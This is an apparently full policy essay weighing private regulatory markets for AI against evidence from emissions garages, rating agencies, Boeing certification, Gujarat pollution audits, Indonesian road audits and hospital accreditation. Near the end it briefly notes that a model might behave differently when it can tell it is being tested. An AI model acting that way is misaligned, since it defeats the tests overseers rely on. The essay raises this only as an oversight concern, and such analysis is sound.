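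Random assignment would remove the selection problem. In an interview with Capital & Main, Toffel explained that California's workplace safety agency usually inspects sites after complaints or accidents, so the inspected sites are already unusual. Toffel's team therefore studied inspections at randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries, where injury claims fell by 9.4% over the next four years. Because these were government inspections, the result is better evidence for spot tests than for accreditation.

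### Competing garages in New York

New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions, and drivers choose which garage to use. Because the state fixes the fee at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, a garage cannot compete on price, but it can attract customers by passing their cars.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010 and counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles. Each additional rival was associated with a pass rate 0.07 percentage points higher, or 0.09 points after controlling for neighbourhood and for each car's mileage, age, make and model. About 7% of cars failed, so an increase of 0.07 points means that roughly one in every 100 cars that should fail passes instead.

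A garage that failed a car risked losing much more than the test fee. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the next year. Service and repairs for a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost an estimated $2,200 a year, about half of which was typically gross profit for the garage, so losing one such customer could cost it about $1,100 a year. An AI verifier that also sold consulting or security work to its clients would similarly risk losing that business if it failed them, even if the government fixed the price of verification.

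Higher pass rates in areas with many garages do not prove that the garages were lenient, because the cars there might be cleaner. However, some garages test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a city's or a power company's, so they have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise when there were more rivals nearby. Competition also made little difference for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.

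A mechanic can erase the fault codes from a car's computer just before a test, but this also resets several indicators that show whether the computer has had time to check the car. New York lets cars from model years 1996 to 2000 pass with two indicators unset, but allows newer cars only one, so erasing the codes works better on the older cars. Competition raised pass rates more for the cars that were easier to manipulate, which is hard to explain by differences in how clean the cars were.

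Bennett and colleagues found that each extra rival up to the sixth had an effect, though a smaller one than the rival before it. Competition mostly reduced the number of strict garages. New garages responded to competition with more leniency than established ones did, which is discouraging for regulatory markets, since every private regulator would be new at first. But new AI regulators could offer introductory discounts, which New York's new garages could not.

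Each additional rival accounts for only a small part of the total cheating. Bennett and colleagues cite estimates from California, Mexico and New York that garages fraudulently pass between 20% and 50% of the cars that should fail. The larger problem may be that the person who wants a pass chooses the inspector, however many inspectors compete. The study cannot settle this, because even a garage with no rivals within two blocks usually has some a short drive away.

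New York already used spot tests, and they did not stop the leniency. In 2010 the state's motor vehicle department carried out nearly 7,000 audits of garages, some undercover. After these audits and customer complaints, it revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

If a tenth of the garages had been lenient and the state had revoked licences only from them, a lenient garage would have had about a 6% chance of losing its licence that year. Leniency would have been profitable unless the licence was worth more than about 17 times the yearly gain from being lenient. A government can therefore run thousands of spot tests, as New York did, and still deter too little, though this does not show that spot tests fail in general.

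Making the test harder to manipulate may work better than adding audits. Researchers at the University of California, Riverside, erased the fault codes of failing cars and found that half of the cars could then pass a test that allowed two unset indicators. Reducing the limit to one unset indicator halved the opportunity for fraud.

### Credit ratings after a third agency grew

A company that wants to sell bonds pays a credit rating agency to judge how likely it is to repay. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated this business until a third agency, Fitch, became a serious competitor. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as Fitch grew, the two older agencies' ratings rose and became less closely correlated with the yields investors demanded and worse at predicting defaults.

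The decline in accuracy suggests that the agencies had lowered their standards, since higher ratings alone could mean that companies had become safer. But Fitch did not gain customers at random. It might, for example, have grown fastest in industries whose companies were getting more generous ratings for some other reason. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the rise in ratings in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* and found that the result was sensitive to controls for differences between industries. The evidence that competition corrupted credit ratings is therefore weaker than the evidence from New York's garages, where the researchers had several ways to rule out other explanations.

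Clark and Hadfield cite the case of S&P, which had to withdraw some of its ratings because of errors and then won back business by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors. This episode runs counter to the theory that agencies that want to protect their reputations should resist the pressure to be lenient.

Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a remark that ratings quality has "surprisingly few friends", because issuers want high ratings and investors don't want downgrades. This is a reason to doubt that customers will insist on strict AI verifiers. A hospital choosing between two diagnostic systems would want an honest assessment of both. But once it had bought one and trained its staff to use it, the hospital would have a lot of trouble if the verifier withdrew its approval.

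Competition can do little good or harm if clients rarely switch. Clark and Hadfield say the United Kingdom's regulators of lawyers have mostly kept their old methods because each is tied to a professional title, so a barrister who wanted a different regulator would have to qualify again. Easier switching would put more pressure on regulators to improve. But New York's garages were most lenient towards drivers who could most easily go elsewhere, so easy switching is safe only if officials can tell which regulators are good.

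### The rating agencies in 2008

Hadfield and Clark blame weak government supervision both for the rating agencies' failure in 2008 and for the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. If they are right, governments could avoid similar failures with AI through more funding and determination, though these might not be enough if the outcomes were also too hard to measure.

Clark and Hadfield's 2019 preprint gives a fuller history of credit ratings. Investors originally paid for them. In the 1930s, US officials began writing ratings into financial rules, for example by prohibiting banks from buying bonds with low ratings. In the 1970s, the agencies started charging the companies that issued the bonds. These companies were then paying the same agencies whose good ratings they needed to sell bonds to banks and pension funds.

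The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) first designated approved credit rating agencies in 1973, but it did not supervise them and it shielded them from lawsuits by people who had relied on their ratings. A 2006 law gave the SEC more power over the agencies but prohibited it from regulating "the substance of credit ratings" or the methods behind them. The SEC could suspend an agency for failing to supply information or for lacking the resources to produce ratings with integrity. This oversight was weaker than process accreditation, which examines methods.

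Hadfield and Clark's explanation fits most of this history. Officials had plenty of warning. Orange County, California, had the highest possible rating a few months before it filed for bankruptcy in 1994, and the energy company Enron had high ratings right up to its bankruptcy in 2001. For ordinary corporate bonds, officials could have compared ratings with defaults, as Becker and Milbourn later did.

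The mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis were harder to judge by results, because they tended to fail together. Suppose an agency gave its top rating to 1,000 securities, all of which would fail if house prices fell across the country, and the chance of such a fall was 5% a year. The chance of ten years without a failure would be 60% (0.95^10). Because the securities all depended on the same event, their record over that decade would provide hardly more evidence than one security's would, though an official might think each had separately proved safe.

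Officials could count defaults on these securities, but too late for the count to be useful. They could have looked earlier at what the agencies assumed about house prices, but the 2006 law stopped them from regulating the agencies' methods. Lax oversight was therefore the main cause, and rare, correlated failures made it more damaging. AI systems could have the same problem if many products use one underlying model. A verifier might approve 1,000 of them and see no failures until a single flaw in the shared model made many fail at once.

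The government also struggled to discipline the agencies after the crisis. A 2010 law created an office in the SEC to review every approved agency at least once a year, but its published reports did not name the agencies that broke the rules. There were ten approved agencies by then, though Moody's and S&P still dominated. So many financial rules relied on their ratings that officials could not credibly threaten to withdraw either one's approval. This counts against one benefit Hadfield and Clark claim for regulatory markets, that one private regulator could serve many countries. The more governments rely on a regulator's approval, the more disruptive it is for any of them to revoke its licence.

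### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 because new flight-control software behaved in ways that Boeing had documented poorly and the pilots had not been trained to handle. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification of Boeing's aircraft to Boeing. Before 2004, the FAA appointed the engineers who did this work, and they reported directly to the FAA, although the manufacturer paid them. Under the newer system, the manufacturer chose and managed the staff.

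Clark and Hadfield describe several government investigations that found serious problems before the crashes. A 2011 investigation reviewed the FAA's audits for 2005 to 2008 and found 45 cases where the FAA failed to catch faults in the certification of safety systems. In one case, there was no evidence that anyone had performed critical tests on a new engine component. In 2012, investigators confirmed complaints that FAA managers had overruled staff who tried to hold Boeing accountable.

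A 2015 investigation found that one FAA inspector was responsible for nearly 400 people doing certification work and had reviewed only nine of them in a year. The FAA's oversight concentrated on checklists and minor paperwork errors instead of the systems most important to safety. Its inspector staffing model left out the office that oversaw Boeing.

The Boeing case is strong evidence of lax oversight, because an official who asked for the missing test results would have learned that they didn't exist, without having to measure the probability of a crash. It is not evidence about competition, because Boeing was not choosing among rival overseers.

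Even so, it mattered that the outcome was hard to measure. Fatal crashes are so rare that a new aircraft's record could not have warned officials before the first crash, so they had to rely on documents, tests and engineering judgement. Wilson's theory of procedural organisations would predict the shift towards checking paperwork, though a shortage of inspectors and the managers' closeness to Boeing may explain it just as well.

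Clark and Hadfield imagine that an independent company could have overseen the Boeing 737 MAX instead. The FAA would have given it the goals of guaranteeing that new aircraft were safe and that typical pilots could learn to fly them within a day of study. Officials could check the second goal by training a group of pilots for a day and testing them in a simulator. Before the aircraft flew, they could check the first goal only through tests of this kind.

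The pilot test would have been a good proxy metric if it had covered the new software, but somebody would have had to realise in advance that pilots might struggle with it. An independent company that expected to lose its licence over a crash would have had more reason to look for such problems than Boeing's own managers did. For AI, governments would also have to choose tests before they knew which weakness would matter, and they might not be able to correct those tests after a failure.

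### What carries over to AI

Certified factories may reduce injuries partly because they can count them, even though the certificate does not require a particular injury rate. A safety manager who introduces a new procedure can see within a year or so whether fewer people are getting hurt, and can change the procedure if it isn't working.

A company that runs a customer-service chatbot could similarly learn from complaints, so process accreditation might work fairly well there. A developer trying to prevent a biological attack would get no such feedback, so the 20% reduction in injuries is a poor guide to how much accreditation would reduce the rarest AI harms.

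The evidence on leniency has a similar limit. Bennett and colleagues inferred leniency from garages' pass rates, not from measurements of each car's exhaust. This worked because garages tested millions of fairly similar cars, so the differences between individual cars averaged out. Officials could compare AI verifiers the same way if thousands of companies needed checks on similar hiring software. With only five developers of advanced models, though, the differences between clients would not average out, and competition could make verifiers much more lenient than New York's garages without anyone being able to show it.

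The pressure on AI verifiers could also be stronger. The average garage in the study tested about 600 cars a year, so losing one customer over a failed test would barely reduce its income. A verifier with five clients of equal size would lose a fifth of its income if one left. On the other hand, an AI developer might want an honest verifier because it could lose a great deal if its model caused a disaster, whereas a driver suffers very little from owning a polluting car. Officials could also watch ten verifiers more easily than 11,000 garages.

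Even when an outcome can be measured, companies that know how officials measure it can mislead them. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes how Volkswagen installed devices that could detect a laboratory test and make the car run differently. Measurements taken on the road were far more reliable. For AI, the closest equivalent to road measurements would be records of how people use a model and what it does for them. These could reveal common kinds of misbehaviour that a model does not show in tests, but not a dangerous ability that nobody has used yet.

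None of these studies changed who pays the inspector while keeping everything else the same, so they cannot separate the effect of competition from the effect of being paid by the client. A field experiment with environmental auditors in Gujarat, India, comes closer.

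## Field experiments on auditor pay and random checks

Factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat must hire an environmental auditor every year. In 2009 the state's pollution regulator let economists change how some auditors got their clients and their pay. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report that these auditors became much more honest and that the factories they audited then polluted less. This is the best evidence that outside checks can keep private overseers honest. But the economists changed several things at once, including the client's freedom to choose its auditor, which a regulatory market depends on.

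### Gujarat's accredited auditors

On paper, Gujarat accredited its auditors fairly strictly. Each team needed four members with degrees in specified subjects, and the regulator recertified teams every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and a firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Auditors visited each factory three times a year to measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases. They could lose their certification for filing a false report.

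However, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and the regulator barely looked at the reports. Factories paid about $480 on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about $800. The low price alone suggested that auditors were skipping some measurements.

The economists checked the reports by sending engineers to repeat the measurements at a sample of factories still under the old system. For particulate matter (dust and soot), the auditors had reported that 7% of factories were over the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

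This is what we would expect from the third step of the collapse argument. The auditors had approved qualifications, competed for clients and reported the results those clients wanted. But the collapse claim is about outcomes that cannot be measured, and pollution can be. Gujarat's system had decayed because officials didn't check results that they could have checked.

### Four changes at once

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The economists randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

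1. The economists assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover a proper audit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning. These back-checks covered the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
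4. From the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

To compare different pollutants, the economists subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading and divided the difference by that pollutant's standard deviation, a measure of how much readings normally vary. If an auditor reported 140 units, the engineers measured 200 and the standard deviation was 100, the result would be −0.6. Pollution fluctuates from day to day, so one low result is weak evidence of misreporting, but an auditor whose results average well below zero is probably understating pollution deliberately.

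The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. It did not end them, since 39% of the auditors' particulate readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

Better auditors can't explain the improvement. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Within the same firm, auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at factories in the new system than at factories in the old one. An official who examined only a firm's staff and qualifications could not have predicted this difference, because they were the same in both cases.

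About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system than at those in the comparison group. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic waste in water, a change of that size would be roughly 43 milligrams per litre, compared with a legal limit of 30. The fall was mostly in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. The average also depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When the economists capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14.

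The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest factories made almost all of the reductions, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. It issued a closure warning or disconnected the power after more than 70% of readings above ten times the limit, but after less than 10% of readings up to 1.5 times the limit. Making audits more honest therefore seems to have reduced pollution only where factories expected the regulator to act on the results.

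### What the back-checks achieved alone

Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four changes because they had too few factories to test each one. They also doubted that some of the changes would work alone. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business, and the back-checks would have to outweigh that incentive. If auditors were paid more without checks, they could keep the extra money without changing their reports.

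There is some evidence about the separate parts of the new system. Auditors in it reported higher pollution from the start, before anyone had promised to pay for accuracy or specified a penalty for bad work. Their reported readings then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, while readings under the old system stayed flat. Late in the experiment, the engineers also made back-checks at factories under the old system, where auditors had not expected any. Auditors then reported more accurately at those factories if one of their clients had recently been back-checked. This suggests that the checks had some effect even when clients chose the auditor, but the economists call the evidence tentative, and neither this comparison nor the one for accuracy pay was randomised.

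A regulatory market would keep the back-checks but drop random assignment and central payment, since clients would choose and pay their regulators. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the middle option, in which a government pays private testers with a fee collected from developers. But random assignment removes much of the reason to invest in new methods, because an auditor who invents a cheaper or better one gets no extra clients.

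Accuracy pay could restore some of that incentive, and it may be the most useful part of the experiment for defenders of regulatory markets. It rewarded auditors for being right without making them responsible for how much the factories polluted. A government that can't count catastrophes could make a licence depend on how often a second check confirms a private regulator's findings. This would be a real outcome target, though it would measure the quality of oversight rather than public safety.

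The economists estimated, very tentatively, that the new system cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300. They also warned that the effects might fade after two years, for example if back-checkers began colluding with auditors. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, with software choosing the auditors and factories paying a fixed fee. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes this reform but gives no results from the statewide scheme, so the long-term effect remains unclear. (It also puts the original fall in air and water pollutants at 28%, a figure that hides the lack of a clear effect on air.)

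### More government inspections

During the same period, the economists randomly selected some factories for more frequent inspections by the government itself. These extra inspections had only a weak effect, which *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) attributes to poor targeting. When officials chose where to go, they inspected half of the factories less than once a year and might make ten visits to the ones they expected to be dirtiest. In the economists' model, inspections chosen by officials reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

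That figure comes from a simulation, but it is a reason not to assume that more spot tests are always better. Random checks expose every regulator to some risk and let officials estimate without bias how common bad work is. Targeted checks are more likely to find the worst cases if officials know where to look. Gujarat's officials knew a fair amount about which factories were dirty, although the economists judged their information to be poor.

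With ten private AI regulators, officials could check all ten every year and would mainly need to decide which clients and models to test. They could pick some at random and others based on tips from rivals or gaps in the records. Relying only on tips would be risky, because a regulator that nobody complained about could expect to be left alone.

### Certain audits of Indonesian roads

A government might also try to deter bad work by making an audit certain. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) tested this in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build gravel roads with public money. Each village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. In randomly chosen areas, villages learned before construction began that auditors would definitely come and read out their findings at a public meeting.

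Olken estimated how much money had gone missing by comparing what each village said it had spent on its road with a separate estimate of what the road had cost. For that estimate, engineers dug ten holes in each road to work out how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and surveyors collected local prices and wages. Some material always blows away or settles, so the team also built four short test roads with known quantities of material to learn how much loss was normal.

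About 28% of the money for the road was unaccounted for in villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, compared with about 19% in villages where an audit was certain. Estimates of the reduction range from 5 to 9 percentage points, depending on the method and whether structures such as culverts are included, and the smallest estimates could be due to chance. Olken's overall figure is about eight points.

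These audits checked the people building the roads, not private overseers, so the study is only indirect evidence about AI regulators. Nearly a fifth of the money still went missing when everyone knew the auditors were coming. Deterrence depends on the punishment, and a guaranteed audit doesn't guarantee punishment. The auditors found some problem in 90% of villages, but most problems were procedural, which is suspicious but doesn't prove that anyone stole the money. Half of the villages had not kept their spending ledger properly, for instance, and 38% had not followed the purchasing rules.

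The threat seems to have worked better where village heads had more to lose from exposure. Olken estimated that only about 6% of spending was missing in audited villages whose head faced an election within two years. An AI regulator that could lose its licence over an adverse finding would have more to fear than most of these village heads did, but only if the finding could survive an appeal.

Villages with better administrative scores from the auditors had less money missing, while the auditors' scores for the physical quality of the road did not predict it. Officials can therefore use process audits as a warning, though not as proof. But Olken could establish this only because the engineers had measured the roads separately, and without such measurements nobody would know which documents to worry about.

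People also shifted to things the auditors didn't examine, as Holmström and Milgrom's theory would predict. Project officials' relatives got more of the jobs when an audit was certain.

Olken also tried to get villagers to monitor the projects by handing out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending. This reduced missing wages but had no effect on missing materials, which made up a larger share of the cost. Workers had a personal reason to make sure they got paid, but not to check how much rock was delivered.

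### Surprise visits to Danish hospitals

Another way to strengthen a check is to give no warning. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* on 23 of Denmark's 30 public hospitals. All 23 expected an accreditation visit on a known date. Surveyors came on that date at 11 hospitals and about three months early at the other 12. Teams of one doctor and one nurse rated the hospitals against 113 indicators.

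Hospitals fully met 96.0% of the standards on unannounced visits and 96.5% on announced ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.54).

The trial's 16,202 ratings provided less information than that many independent ratings would have, because ratings from the same hospital tended to be similar. The researchers had planned for a correlation of 0.01 within hospitals, but it was 0.11. With about 700 ratings per hospital, a standard approximation divides the sample by 1 + 703 × 0.11, or about 78. That leaves the equivalent of about 200 independent ratings, compared with the roughly 2,000 the researchers had planned for. The published margin of error runs from 2.5 points worse to 1.3 points better. This would rule out the 5-point difference they had expected, but the margin may be too narrow.

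A bigger problem is that the researchers had agreed not to publish individual hospitals' results or let them affect accreditation, so managers who knew the date had little reason to make their hospitals look better than usual. The trial therefore doesn't show whether surprise matters when a licence is at stake. The surveyors' ratings were also partly subjective, and a good hospital may have little to hide.

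Australia, by contrast, made short-notice assessments compulsory for all public and private hospitals after a trial in 2017, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*. The same paper notes that the Danish trial did not examine whether unannounced visits change a hospital's safety culture. Neither country's approach is quite the same as a back-check, in which a second team surveys the same hospital again, as some governments do to check on accreditors.

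A newer trial could show whether checking documents is a reasonable substitute for visiting a site. Andarge, Evans and Ferraro (2026), in *A Randomized Experiment of Offsite Compliance Monitoring Activities in Environmental Regulations*, planned to assign about 126 wastewater facilities in Wisconsin to either a desk audit or an on-site inspection. The trial is due to finish at the end of December 2026 and will compare how many violations each method finds. But a desk audit might find as many violations as an inspection and still miss the most harmful ones.

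### Why the Gujarat measurements could be repeated

Back-checks worked in Gujarat because a second engineer could go to the same pipe, take another sample and get a reading on the same scale. The two readings could differ for reasons other than misreporting, but officials could average out those differences over many samples. In AI, the equivalent would be a second team repeating a private regulator's test on the same model.

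| Condition | How Gujarat met it | What AI oversight would need |
|---|---|---|
| **The same object** | The same outlet or chimney, usually within a couple of weeks | The exact model version, with the same tools, filters and settings |
| **The same method** | Standard equipment and procedures | The regulator's test materials, computing budget and scoring rules |
| **An agreed scale** | Concentration of a pollutant, with a legal limit | A definition of failure that two teams apply in the same way |
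| **A disinterested checker** | Colleges that could not audit these factories | Testers who don't depend on the developer or the regulator for work |
| **A measure close to the harm** | The pollutant itself | A test result that tracks the danger |
| **Consequences** | Bonuses for accurate auditors and penalties for dirty factories | A real chance that a bad result costs the regulator money or its licence |

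AI is easier to check than wastewater in one respect. The water in a pipe has gone by the time the second engineer arrives, but a developer can store an exact copy of a model, and a second team can cheaply run thousands of tests on it. Suppose a regulator reports that a model refuses 98% of a certain kind of harmful request, and officials try 1,000 new requests of that kind. They should see about 980 refusals, give or take four or five. If they see 900, either the report is wrong or the two teams tested different things, and the stored copy and test records should show which.

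This works only for fairly common failures. If the model fails once in 10,000 requests, a set of 1,000 would miss the problem about 90% of the time. Officials would need far more requests, or attackers who know where to look, and attackers' results depend on their skill. The model would also have to behave the same way in both tests as it does in ordinary use, and it might not if it can tell it is being tested.

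Olken's test roads suggest a way to check a private regulator's skill. Officials could plant a weakness in a copy of a model, give the copy to the regulator as an ordinary job and see whether the regulator found the weakness. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical version of this idea, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. Officials could score regulators because they would know the right answer in advance. But they could plant only the kinds of weakness they had thought of, and the test would work only if regulators couldn't tell a planted case from a real one.

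The fifth condition is probably the hardest, because two teams can agree with each other and both be wrong. A carbon credit, for example, is supposed to represent emissions that a project prevented, so its value depends on what would have happened without the project, which no auditor can measure. Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025) cites a review of 2,346 projects, which estimated that more than 84% of their credits did not reflect real reductions. Benedict Probst, who led the review, told Mongabay that the methods would often still be flawed even with better audits.

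Some AI oversight is more like checking wastewater in Gujarat than checking carbon credits. A second team can count how often a hiring system rejects equally qualified men and women, which measures the harm almost directly. It can also check whether a safeguard blocks the requests that the regulator said it blocked. But for the risk that a model helps someone cause a pandemic, repeating a test can show only whether the regulator reported its result honestly. Officials would still have to judge how relevant the test is to the risk.

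## Two mixed regimes in health care

Two US health agencies have tried combinations much like the one defenders of regulatory markets propose for AI. Since 1965, private accreditors have inspected hospitals on behalf of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. For decades the government also re-inspected a sample of those hospitals to see what the accreditors had missed. From 2017 to 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ran a pilot in which it assessed companies that make medical software and planned to track how their products performed in use.

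Hospital accreditation is the better test of the collapse claim. It is a long-running scheme in which private overseers compete for paying clients, and officials can count patient deaths, the outcome that matters most.

### How private approval counts for Medicare

A hospital must meet federal health and safety conditions before Medicare will pay it. To show that it does, the hospital can ask a state agency for an inspection or pay a private accreditor approved by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). Medicare treats an accredited hospital as meeting the conditions. According to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025), 82% of hospitals used a private accreditor in the 2021 fiscal year.

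Four accreditors competed for these hospitals. The Joint Commission, a nonprofit, held 2,922 of the 3,509 accreditations, and its rivals held 392, 115 and 80.

CMS approves each accreditor for up to six years after comparing its standards with Medicare's and reviewing its inspection methods, training, staff qualifications and finances. This is process accreditation, but CMS also checked whether accreditors missed serious deficiencies, meaning problems that substantially limit a hospital's ability to provide adequate care or that endanger patients. State inspectors surveyed a sample of accredited hospitals within 60 days of the accreditor's visit, without knowing the accreditor's findings. If they found a serious deficiency that the accreditor had not reported, CMS judged whether it had probably existed when the accreditor visited.

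These re-surveys resemble Gujarat's back-checks. But the hospitals still chose and paid their accreditors, so the scheme is closer to a regulatory market than the Gujarat experiment was.

### What the second inspections found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined state inspectors' re-surveys of 500 hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission, covering fiscal years 2000 to 2002 (*Medicare*, 2004). The inspectors found serious deficiencies at 157 hospitals, and the Joint Commission had missed the problems at 123 of them (78%).

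CMS reports a lower figure because it divides the misses by all the hospitals in the sample, including those without serious deficiencies. The Joint Commission's miss rate by that measure was 25%. GAO warned that this measure can hide poor performance. Suppose inspectors re-survey 200 hospitals and find serious deficiencies at 60, and the accreditor had missed them at 40 of those. Its miss rate is 20%. If only 20 of 200 hospitals have serious deficiencies the next year and the accreditor misses all of them, its rate falls to 10%.

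| Fiscal year | Accreditors covered | Hospitals re-surveyed | Share where the accreditor missed a serious deficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2000** | Joint Commission | 184 | 27% |
| **2001** | Joint Commission | 204 | 24% |
| **2002** | Joint Commission | 112 | 22% |
| **2018** | All | 107 | 47% |
| **2019** | All | 99 | 42% |

The later figures come from CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations* (2026) and don't prove that accreditors became worse. State inspectors may have become stricter, and the newer measure counts a hospital as a miss even if the accreditor caught one serious deficiency but overlooked another. The 2019 sample had only 99 hospitals, so the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, and the fall from 47% to 42% could be chance. Still, these figures provide no evidence that years of re-surveys and reports to Congress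 lowered the miss rate.

The state inspectors were not a very reliable standard either. Between 2000 and 2002 they found serious deficiencies in more than 45% of their surveys in California, Illinois and Ohio, in less than 10% in Florida and New York, and in none of at least 15 surveys in Louisiana. If Louisiana's hospitals had been as likely to have problems as the rest of the sample, the chance of 15 clean results in a row would have been about 0.4% (0.69^15). Either its hospitals were unusually good or its inspectors missed problems too.

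The Joint Commission blamed the disparity partly on the time between the two visits and on states' different readings of the rules. It also objected that GAO had ignored problems that Joint Commission inspectors found and hospitals then fixed. The deficiencies were also rare, at about 2% of the requirements that state inspectors checked. But some of the missed deficiencies would be hard to excuse. At one Alabama hospital, the Joint Commission had not reported that exits lacked emergency lighting or that nobody had inspected the fire alarms and sprinklers that year.

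Competing accreditors also differ in how often they deny hospitals accreditation. In 2021 the Joint Commission denied accreditation 4 times in 913 surveys, and its largest rival, DNV, did so 13 times in 167. Accreditors must deny any new applicant with a serious deficiency, so new applicants may account for most of these denials. DNV surveyed 42 new applicants and the Joint Commission 35, a difference too small to explain the gap. DNV might be stricter or attract weaker hospitals. CMS also says that some accreditors classify serious problems as minor ones, which makes their number of denials misleadingly low.

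There were too few re-surveys to show which accreditor was better. CMS re-surveyed 3% of accredited hospitals in 2019. At that rate, an accreditor with 115 hospitals would have three or four re-surveyed each year, and comparing it reliably with its rivals would take decades.

### Why accreditors kept their recognition

Under the rules in force in 2004, a miss rate of 20% or more was supposed to trigger a review of an accreditor's authority. The Joint Commission's rate exceeded 20% in all three years that GAO examined. But CMS could not put it on probation or withdraw its recognition, because Congress had written that recognition into law in 1965. Congress removed that statutory recognition in 2008, and since July 2010 the Joint Commission has needed CMS's approval like any other accreditor.

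The Joint Commission has kept its approval, and no hospital accreditor appears to have lost recognition for missing too many deficiencies. CMS says it could withdraw recognition from an accreditor that misses egregious deficiencies, but would rather stop recognising the hospital's accreditation and work out with the accreditor what went wrong. In 2020 CMS renewed the Joint Commission's approval for two years, although it can grant six. The shorter term may have been a mild penalty, or at least a way to review the accreditor again sooner.

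CMS would find it very hard to go further. If it revoked the Joint Commission's recognition, more than 2,900 hospitals would need a new overseer, and the other three accreditors together oversaw fewer than 600. In September 2021, accreditors had a backlog of 602 hospital surveys because of the pandemic. State agencies would have to take on many of the hospitals, but they give some of this work low priority, which CMS cites as one reason private accreditation has grown.

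The Joint Commission had almost no chance of losing its recognition, no matter how often state inspectors caught its mistakes, so more accurate re-surveys would have made little difference. The hospital evidence therefore supports the critics' prediction that a mixed regime can fail to discipline private overseers, although the failure here was mainly due to weak enforcement rather than poor measurement.

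A GAO report from the late 1970s records the health department's view that the first round of re-surveys led the Joint Commission to improve its fire safety standards and inspection procedures. But about twenty years later, fire safety and other building problems were still the largest category of deficiencies it missed. State inspectors found 107 serious deficiencies of this kind between 2000 and 2002, and the Joint Commission had missed 87 of them.

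Officials also failed to pass on some of what they learned. State inspectors conducted more than 1,000 surveys over five years in response to complaints about long-term care hospitals that the Joint Commission had surveyed, but GAO found that the Joint Commission did not always receive the results. It could not correct a weakness in its inspections if it did not know what its own inspectors had missed.

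### Replacing the miss rate with a process measure

Some accreditors also sell consulting, including mock inspections, to the hospitals they inspect. In 2017 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on hospitals that kept their accreditation despite safety problems so severe that Medicare had expelled two of them. The next year, CMS asked for comments on accreditors' conflicts of interest and received 128. About half said that consulting created no conflict, and most of those came from accreditors and the health care facilities that bought the consulting.

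CMS proposed new rules in February 2024 and published the final version on 16 June 2026, to take effect a year later. Fierce Healthcare's *CMS tightens oversight of accreditation facilities, limits fee-based consulting* explains that accreditors may not sell consulting to a client before its first survey, during the last 12 months of a 36-month accreditation period, or in response to a complaint. An accreditor's owners and staff may not take part in the survey of a hospital they have ties to. Accreditors must also withdraw accreditation from any facility that Medicare expels.

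These rules fix some obvious problems, but an accreditor can still sell consulting to an established client for the first two years of each cycle, and hospitals still choose and pay their accreditors.

The 2024 proposal would have kept the re-surveys and added a second check, with government observers accompanying accreditors on their inspections. The final rule drops the re-surveys, which CMS had suspended in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The American Hospital Association (2024) had asked for a move to direct observation and called a proposal to remove hospitals' recognised status after some of these checks "overly punitive".

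With the re-surveys gone, CMS will replace the old miss rate with a "process disparity rate", which is the share of the Medicare conditions an accreditor should have examined during an inspection that it didn't examine. An accreditor that examines 18 of 20 such conditions has a rate of 10%, even if it looked at the sprinklers and missed that they were broken. Observers can still report the broken sprinklers, but this doesn't change the rate.

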